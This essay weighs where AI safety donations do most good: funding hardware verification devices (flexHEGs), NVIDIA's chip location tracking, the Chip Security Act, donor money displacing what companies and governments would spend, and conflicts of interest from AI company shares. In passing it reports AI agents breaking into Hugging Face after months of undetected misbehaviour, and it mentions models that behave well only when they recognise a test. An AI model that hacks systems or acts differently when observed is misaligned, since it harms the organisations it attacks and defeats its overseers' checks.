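FlexHEGs, the trusted processors in sealed enclosures, are the most ambitious of the proposed devices. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out the idea in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* in August 2024. Two of the four authors worked at ARIA, the British research agency that later commissioned the more detailed study by Petrie and Aarne.

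That autumn the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited individuals, charities and companies to apply for a share of $1 million to $4 million. The fund recommended $4.1 million in grants, slightly above that range, in *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*. Jaan Tallinn supplied $2.7 million, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute $1 million, and the donor Blake Borgeson the rest. About three-quarters went to three companies: $1.34 million to Earendil, $1.23 million to Amodo Design and $461,000 to TamperSec. Most of the remainder went to university groups.

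Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered another $2 million to $10 million in 2025. If Longview spent the full $10 million, the two rounds total about $14 million, less than 1% of what philanthropists are giving to AI safety in 2026. That total excludes ARIA's spending and whatever NVIDIA has spent on its own tools.

There seems to be no public count of the engineers doing this work. At $300,000 per person per year, $4.1 million pays for fewer than 14 person-years, so donors probably support dozens of full-time engineers at most.

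### What a working device might cost

Few cost figures have been published, but Longview gave one in its call for a new organisation to build flexHEGs. It proposed $2 million to $10 million of seed money, with the goal of working devices within two to three years. If experienced engineers cost $500,000 a year each, the figure used earlier for security specialists, $10 million would pay for six or seven engineers for three years, and $2 million for two engineers for two years. Longview expected the work to take many person-years. Its figures are a target in an advertisement for founders, so the real cost could be several times higher.

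A more serious programme might have three teams of 20 engineers working on separate designs, plus 20 people trying to break them. At the same rate, it would cost $40 million a year, or $120 million over three years. That is many times what donors have spent, but only 2.5% of this year's philanthropic giving to AI safety.

Nobody knows what a mass-produced secure enclosure would cost per chip. At $1,000 each, fitting out one cluster of 100,000 chips would cost $100 million. This would be a small addition for the owner. Britain's Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 ($55,000) per chip, so another $1,000 would add less than 2%. For a donor, it would use up most of the three-year development budget on a single customer.

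### Why money might work unusually well

Engineers can write down in advance what a chip mechanism has to do. Longview, for example, wanted a location check that was accurate to within about 100 to 500 km and could withstand sophisticated attempts to fool it. Engineers can test a prototype against that standard, whereas a theory of why AI models deceive people may take years to assess.

Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, does the same for the larger device, which must keep data secret and unaltered, stay available to its owner, and contain no hidden channel for spying. As evidence that this is possible, Dalrymple cites HACMS, a project from 2013 to 2017 in which the US defence research agency DARPA funded software designed to have no exploitable bugs. But a flexHEG also needs a physical enclosure, and a proof about software can't rule out physical attacks, such as drilling into the enclosure.

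The people needed already work in other industries. Longview was looking for founders with experience designing, manufacturing and securing hardware, and didn't ask for a background in AI safety. Good engineering firms can also save time. ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) describes Amodo Design as an engineering partner that helps its teams overcome hardware problems. One team went from an idea to a field-ready battery for Arctic instruments in three months, which ARIA says could have taken up to four years with traditional funding. That is encouraging, but the battery didn't have to withstand sabotage by a government, as a chip mechanism would.

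Donors can also pay people to attack the resulting mechanisms. Longview considered dedicated teams, closed competitions in which vetted experts get time and resources, and open competitions that anyone can enter. A successful attack is clear evidence of a flaw, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of safety because a state could spend more and keep trying for years.

The last argument is that governments can't require a mechanism that doesn't exist. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that an industry group that includes NVIDIA used to object that chip tracking was untested and might be infeasible. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that engineers had demonstrated location checks on NVIDIA's H100 chips by 2025. Such a demonstration costs little and makes the objection hard to sustain.

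Legislators sometimes act before a design is finished. The Chip Security Act would require location checks but doesn't specify how manufacturers should do them. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, well before NVIDIA's own tool was in wide use. For a simple task like locating a chip, Congress can set the goal and leave the method to industry. That approach would be much riskier for a device that has to convince a rival government.

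### The demand for verification in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By a slightly earlier count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of those at Google and its DeepMind laboratory had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request.

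The letter is good evidence that many people building AI want a way to slow it down, but weaker evidence that they want chip mechanisms in particular. It doesn't mention chips, and Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague. The tools for slowing AI down could turn out to be inspections, reporting rules or protection for whistleblowers. Treaty proposals are more closely tied to chip mechanisms. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and checks compliance partly by tracking chips.

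A month before the letter, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so in a way it could verify. Anthropic also promised to help build the systems this would require. If Anthropic is sincere, a working verification system could be very valuable, because it would remove one of the main reasons the company gives for not slowing down.

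Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that they use general-purpose equipment, and that a developer that secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Earlier arms control systems took decades to build, and the Council on Foreign Relations cites the shortage of time as one reason to doubt that arms control is a workable model for AI.

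The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that verification misses the main problem, which is that governments would have no way to make a large and powerful country comply even if they could reliably detect cheating. One reply is that countries that detect cheating can stop complying too, so the cheater gains only a short lead. Such a short lead may not be worth cheating for while AI progress is slow, but a lead of a few months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

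Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, praised the letter for admitting that society may need to buy time. But he doubted that better oversight or security would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. If he is right, chip mechanisms are useful only if governments use them to stop development before that point.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* connects the letter directly to the tools Amodo hopes to build. Amodo has an interest in making that connection. An AI company offering its own data centre for a trial would be more convincing evidence of demand.

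### Time that money can't buy

Longview acknowledged that major chipmakers may end up designing and producing any mechanism that people use. Outsiders can build add-on devices, prove that an idea works, answer specific technical questions or write software standards. But they can't add a part to a chip that NVIDIA is designing, or install new firmware on an NVIDIA chip unless NVIDIA signs it.

The steps also take a long time in sequence. In the previous section's example, a manufacturer starts redesigning its chips in January 2027, and the new chips cover most leading AI work sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. If the manufacturer first has to wait two to three years for a working flexHEG, the range becomes late 2032 to late 2037. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter noted that many experts consider an intelligence explosion plausible within two years.

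A larger budget might produce a working device a year sooner, and a manufacturer that joined early could save several more years by working in parallel. Longview therefore preferred firmware updates and devices that owners can add to existing chips, and prioritized mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years.

An add-on enclosure could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a tray or a whole rack. If a rack holds 72 chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 1,400 rack enclosures or 100,000 single-chip enclosures. But a larger enclosure has more cables and cooling pipes passing through it, and technicians have to open it whenever anything inside breaks. Nobody has yet shown which size works best in a real data centre.

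### NVIDIA's objections and its own software

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejected built-in controls outright in August 2025, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA's processors run medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI, and anyone who took over a hidden off-switch could disable them. NVIDIA compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993 with a backdoor for itself. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the backdoor undermined users' trust. NVIDIA preferred optional software that customers knew about and controlled.

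The objection is strong against a remote off-switch or a licence that stops a chip when it expires, because a stolen key or a simple mistake could shut down many machines at once. The objection is weaker against a location check or a signed record of a chip's work, which can leak information but needn't be able to stop the chip. Most flexHEG proposals also call for published designs, whereas NVIDIA mainly objected to secret controls. A regulator could exempt hospitals by covering only the chips in large data centres. Longview points out that NVIDIA has itself restricted how well some of its graphics chips mine cryptocurrency, so that enough would be available for gamers.

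NVIDIA has since moved partway towards its critics' position. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that, under a rule dating from 30 November 2026, overseas neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) must use Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free location software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA will verify chips' identities and locations during US government inspections and visit customers itself. NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse.

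Customers therefore still know about the software, but some no longer have a choice. The change also shows how much a manufacturer can do quickly. NVIDIA's tool has spread widely since its introduction in 2025, while flexHEGs are still partial prototypes two years after their first grants. The comparison favors NVIDIA because locating a chip is far easier than checking what it computes, but no outside team could have reached so many customers in that time.

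### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn part of NVIDIA's policy into law. The Commerce Department would have to require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism. Chipmakers would have to report credible signs that chips had reached prohibited users. The department would also have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

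The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, and the Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Support grew in November after media reports linked NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese spy. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Beijing called the allegations unfounded and that the White House had not endorsed the bill at that point. Eastland reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. The package is not yet law, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

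The act will create a market for location checks if it passes. It won't do much for the mechanisms a treaty needs, since it doesn't require anyone to report what a chip is computing. And because it applies to exported chips, other countries would learn nothing from it about American data centres. The most useful part for donors may be the study of further safeguards. A tested prototype could show the Commerce Department that a stronger requirement is practical, if it is ready before the department finishes the study.

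The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that compliance could add to NVIDIA's costs. But if several manufacturers have to meet the same rule, none of them loses sales to the others by complying, a protection that a donor's grant to one manufacturer can't provide.

### Whether China would trust the devices

The United States can enforce export controls without China's agreement, but a treaty would require it. China has already reacted badly to the idea of American tracking of chips. In the summer of 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected security weaknesses in the H20, a chip sold in China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* says the concerns included tracking and positioning functions. Windows Central attributes the concerns at least partly to US officials' talk of adding trackers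 to exported chips. NVIDIA denied, in both English and Chinese, that the H20 had any such functions.

Mandatory tracking could help enforce export controls but make a later treaty harder to reach, because Chinese officials may come to see every chip mechanism as an American spying tool. Buyers in other countries could also switch suppliers because of it. They have few good alternatives now, but that will change if Chinese chips catch up.

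A treaty would have to cover Chinese chips too. NVIDIA now earns almost nothing from sales to Chinese data centres, so features in its newest products would reveal little about Chinese AI development. Devices outside the chip, such as traffic gateways and sealed racks, could in principle work with any manufacturer's hardware. Engineers from both countries could design them together and take samples apart.

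A device that American engineers consider secure is no use for a treaty if their Chinese counterparts can't confirm that it has no hidden back doors. Longview described the possibility of such back doors as a significant barrier to trust, but it did not prioritize direct work on detecting them. It was interested mainly in surveys of the problem, which leaves detection work for another donor to fund.

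### Cheaters who fear being caught

Longview divides potential cheaters into three groups. Minimal adversaries, such as most private companies, aren't actively looking for ways to break the rules. Covert adversaries will cheat if they think they can avoid detection. Overt adversaries, such as a hostile state that has decided to break an agreement openly, don't much care whether they are detected. Longview thinks tamper protection probably can't stop overt adversaries and isn't needed for minimal ones, so it is mainly useful for deterring covert ones.

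Even a small chance of detection can deter someone who has to open many devices. Suppose each opened enclosure has a 0.1% chance of leaving a trace that inspectors later find. If a cheater opens 5,000 enclosures, the chance of leaving at least one such trace is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. This assumes the chances are independent. A state that perfected its method on a few spare devices might leave no trace on any of the others. Attack testing is valuable largely because testers can find such methods first.

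Governments can also introduce the mechanisms in stages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (2025) considers separate uses for particular security problems as well as a comprehensive agreement. Governments could begin with location checks, then add cameras and seals at large data centres, and rely on trusted processors only after hostile testers had spent several years trying to break them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise argues that strictly controlling even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. Early stages would give inspectors practice, but a country could still cheat in areas they did not yet cover.

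### What a donor can buy

The estimates below for firmware, new chips and older chips come from the previous section.

| Step | Published estimate | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Working flexHEG | $2M to $10M to start, 2 to 3 years | Donors and engineers |
| Attack testing | No figure | Donors and security experts |
| Licensing firmware for existing chips | Within a year, if the chips are secure enough | Manufacturers |
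| Building a mechanism into new chips | 1 to 4 years | Manufacturers |
| Replacing older chips | 2.7 to 3.9 years | Data centre owners |
| Compulsory location checks on exports | Close to becoming law | Congress and the Commerce Department |
| Use in rival countries | No figure | Governments, by treaty |

A donor can pay for the first two steps, which on present evidence could use tens of millions of dollars a year. Spending hundreds of millions would make sense only after a manufacturer or government had agreed to use the result. Even then, most of the extra money would pay for hardware that chip owners can easily afford.

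Attack testing is the safest place to start because it needs the least cooperation. A team can buy H100s and try to extract their secret keys or run unauthorised firmware on them. Longview was particularly interested in flaws in the hardware itself, which a manufacturer can't repair after making the chip. If testers find such a flaw in the H100, governments will know not to rely on firmware licences for chips already in use, and manufacturers can fix it in the next design.

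## Whether governments and AI companies would have paid anyway

A donor can fund excellent work and still achieve little if someone else would have paid for it. This is called displacement. The net effect of a dollar is the share of it that doesn't displace other funding.

### The arithmetic of displacement

Suppose a dollar spent on area A does 1 unit of good, but governments or companies would have supplied 70 cents of it anyway. The donor adds 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 units. A dollar spent on area B does 0.5 units of good, but others would have supplied only 20 cents of it, so the donor adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 units. B is the better choice unless others would have supplied less than 60 cents of the dollar in A.

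This leaves out what the other funders do with the money they save. If each dollar they save does v units of good elsewhere, the donor's dollar does 0.3 + 0.7v units of good in area A and 0.4 + 0.2v in area B. The two are equal when v is 0.2, and above that the dollar does more good in area A. But v can also be negative, because an AI company that saves a dollar on safety may spend it on making its models more powerful, which many safety donors consider harmful.

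GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates global health charities, routinely makes this adjustment. Its paper *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates a 20% chance in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and a 65% chance in Togo that one of two large malaria funders would pay for a preventive medicine programme if GiveWell didn't. It also estimates that money from one of those funders, the Global Fund, would do about 14% as much good if spent elsewhere. If that holds for both funders, GiveWell's dollar keeps 83% of its value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo.

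When a reader asked where such probabilities come from, a GiveWell employee called them "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell has sometimes checked what happened to programmes it turned down. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) notes that other funders picked up some of the projects that the Against Malaria Foundation had considered but not funded. AI safety funders could do the same, for example by asking the 41 shortlisted applicants whom the Alignment Project didn't fund whether they found money elsewhere.

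### Warning signs and the response to them

After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, one commentator argued online that donations displace other spending on AI safety more often than donors think. In the commentator's view, AI companies benefit from some safety work because it protects their brands and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. They will pay for that work until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than a dollar spent on stronger models. If an outsider does the same work, they do less of it.

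The commentator also described a slower kind of displacement. Incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. As that effort prevents incidents, the alarm fades and the effort falls. A donor who prevents incidents therefore reduces the pressure on everyone else to work on safety, even if no company would have done the work the donor funded.

How much a donor adds to total spending depends on how strongly governments and AI companies react. If they cut their own spending by $2 for every $1 rise in the total, a donor who gives $3 raises the total by only $1. In general, if they cut r dollars for every $1 rise in the total, each donated dollar raises it by 1/(1 + r) dollars. The donor's effect approaches zero only when r is very large.

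The commentator made exceptions for work that hardly changes how often incidents happen or how visible they are, such as research on aligning much more capable systems and ways to verify a treaty. Political advocacy is another exception, because it helps turn an incident into a law. The thermostat also fails once AI systems are able to take over, since nobody may be left who can respond to the next failure.

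Events in 2026 fit the argument better for companies than for governments. OpenAI rebuilt its containment within four months of the break-in. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Lieu cited the Hugging Face incident, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #179 Part 2*. But the bill is not law, and a day earlier the secretary of state had reportedly told American diplomats to play down talk of a kill switch. Britain increased AISI's budget in October, while CAISI's regular budget was unchanged in early November.

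The argument also assumes that people notice the warning signs. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, the misbehaviour behind the break-in developed over months, and OpenAI didn't know about some of the hacks for weeks. When companies miss incidents, a donor who pays for better detection may increase alarm. And a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test gives no warning, so nobody increases their effort.

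The commentator also suggested that preventing incidents may even be slightly harmful while AI systems are too weak to take over, and that companies should perhaps hold back some methods of controlling AI until later. This is much harder to accept, because it requires somebody to know when the safe period ends and accepts real attacks on organisations for the sake of a political response that might turn out badly. It seems more reasonable to conclude only that donors should heavily discount work that a frightened company would soon do for itself.

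### Which areas others would fund

Nobody has measured displacement in AI safety. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how companies and governments behaved in 2026.

| Kind of spending | What others did | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Security inside AI companies | OpenAI tightened it quickly after the break-in | High |
| Fixing faults that users notice, such as sycophancy | Anthropic had AI agents work on them | High |
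| Location checks on exported chips | NVIDIA built a tool and Congress moved to require one | High |
| Government testing centres | Britain expanded its centre, while Congress was slower | High in Britain, lower in America |
| Computing power for outside researchers | Governments and NVIDIA gave it away | High for small awards, lower for large ones |
| Laboratory trials with beginners | An industry body helped pay for one | Moderate |
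| Devices to verify a treaty | AI companies' staff asked the government to support such tools | Low so far |
| Campaigns to slow AI down | Companies mostly left this to others | Low |

If displacement is 90% for security inside AI companies and 20% for treaty verification, a dollar spent on security has to do eight times as much good, before counting displacement, to match a dollar spent on verification. One explanation for the low rating for verification is that a company gains little by paying for tools that would let everyone slow down together, although Anthropic has promised to help build them. The July letter from AI company employees, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced in full, says that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

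A gift can still be worthwhile despite a high rating if it speeds things up. A donor who pays for a safeguard a year before the company would have done so provides a year of extra protection. That could be valuable if a break-in happens during that year, but the donor shouldn't count the protection that comes afterwards.

In politics, other people's money often opposes the donor's. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic, when announcing its first $20 million for Public First Action, complained about the "vast resources" going to groups that oppose AI safety efforts. If opponents respond to each campaign dollar with 50 cents of equally persuasive spending, the dollar has the net effect of 50 cents, the same as if it had replaced 50 cents that other funders would have given. The commentator who made the thermostat argument replied that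 opponents at least have to spend the money, and that their spending has diminishing returns too.

Donors can also hold back because they wrongly believe that someone else has paid. News reports assumed that Anthropic's gift would fund election advertising. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, Anthropic disclosed two months later, after a reporter asked, that the gift couldn't be used that way. Some donors may have kept their money in the meantime. Transformer thought the mistake might also have attracted donors, because it made the group that received the gift look like a credible opponent to the industry's super PAC.

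### When private money brings in public money

A gift can also bring in money that nobody would otherwise have spent, which GiveWell calls leverage. In GiveWell's hypothetical example, treating a country's children for parasites costs $20 million. A drug company will probably donate medicine worth $3 million, but only if GiveWell supports the programme. If the donation leaves $17 million to pay, each dollar buys about $1.18 of treatment.

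Donors easily overestimate how much money their gifts draw from other funders. GiveWell warns that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor. A government that always intended to fund a project can present its share as a response to a private gift. GiveWell guesses that a donor has more impact when the other funder adds less than a dollar for each dollar the donor gives, because a funder who covers most of the cost probably wanted the project anyway.

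Smith describes Redwood Research's work for OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach, which is the best-documented case in AI safety of private donors funding early work that a much richer institution later needed. But OpenAI is a company, and using work that donors funded isn't the same as adding money to it. In government, NIST put the SL5 Task Force's draft security standard on a workshop agenda, which brought official attention but no public funding. In the Alignment Project, by contrast, a government institute led the fund and OpenAI contributed to it.

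Governments could plausibly take over projects that donors start, but there is little evidence so far that they will. A donor could improve the odds by agreeing with a government beforehand on what the government will pay for if a pilot succeeds.

### Money from AI company shares

Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the "public good", according to AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026). If much of that reaches AI safety, people whose wealth comes from an AI company will pay for a large part of the outside scrutiny of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI creates a similar conflict of interest.

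Critics doubt that this money will support campaigns to slow AI down or testers who set out to embarrass a company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* says it is reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will receive little of it. Groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible could receive a lot. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

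People who join Anthropic tend to believe that a careful company can build very powerful AI safely, and they will naturally give to projects that fit that belief. If the belief is wrong, thousands of donors could make the same mistake in good faith.

The conflict is sharpest for organisations that check the companies. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviews. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from AI companies'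 staff, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient.

Refusing direct gifts doesn't remove every connection. In September the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR depends on Anthropic's success because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, had invested in Anthropic. Protos repeated the allegation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Alexander Berger said they had not gone to Coefficient. Those replies answer the charge of personal profit, but a foundation that holds Anthropic shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

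Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is likely to be the least independent source, because it is part of the company. The fund is a limited liability company, not a foundation, so it has no obligation to give money away. Steven Dean, a law professor, told Marketplace that Anthropic could even take the money back (*Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?*, 2026).

Gifts can influence people before the money arrives. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026), Abraham Rowe writes that many acquaintances now spend more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. Rowe still thinks the new funding will probably be good overall. In response, one reader wanted people to give less weight to the opinions of those with money at stake. Another knew of few convincing cases in which money had corrupted anyone.

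Some of the field has turned against Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes more than 100 people protesting outside its headquarters on the day it went public, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, said many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it is trying to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals compete on safety too. Donors who accept that reply are unlikely to pay for protests against the company.

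Some evidence suggests that employees don't simply donate in their employer's interest. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI staff made political donations that went against their leadership. That shows independence from one company, but not a willingness to oppose the whole industry. Anthropic's chief executive has also called for mandatory outside testing and for government power to block dangerous releases, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Funding strict testing therefore needn't conflict with the company's stated position, though funding a campaign to stop Anthropic in particular would.

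Others connected to the money accept that the conflict exists but think the benefits outweigh it. Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, admitted to "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* but took shares anyway, partly because of the donations they could fund. One reader objected that somebody who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by judging it unsafe. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a harsh critic of effective altruism, would be glad to see Anthropic's staff spend their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone, but he warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky.

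Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its blind spots, and Berger told an audience in July that he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to AP's report on Anthropic's stock market debut. More funders will help only if they think differently, and a hundred Anthropic employees who follow the same adviser add little variety.

Donors can reduce their financial conflict of interest by selling their AI shares before they choose what to fund, though selling won't change their friendships or beliefs. Most Anthropic staff will be able to sell during 2027. Donors who keep their shares in order to give more later, as some advocates of saving recommend, will have the conflict for longer.

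These conflicts matter for displacement because AI companies' shareholders often won't pay for work that the companies won't pay for. A donor with no AI shares probably has the greatest net effect in those areas, such as hostile testing and slowdown advocacy, provided the work is good.

One critic has proposed checking in five years whether groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies have grown more slowly than the rest of the field. Slow growth alone wouldn't prove bias, since those groups might have had weaker proposals. Funders could make the test more informative by publishing their reasons for rejecting proposals and letting reviewers with no stake in an AI company assess a sample of them.
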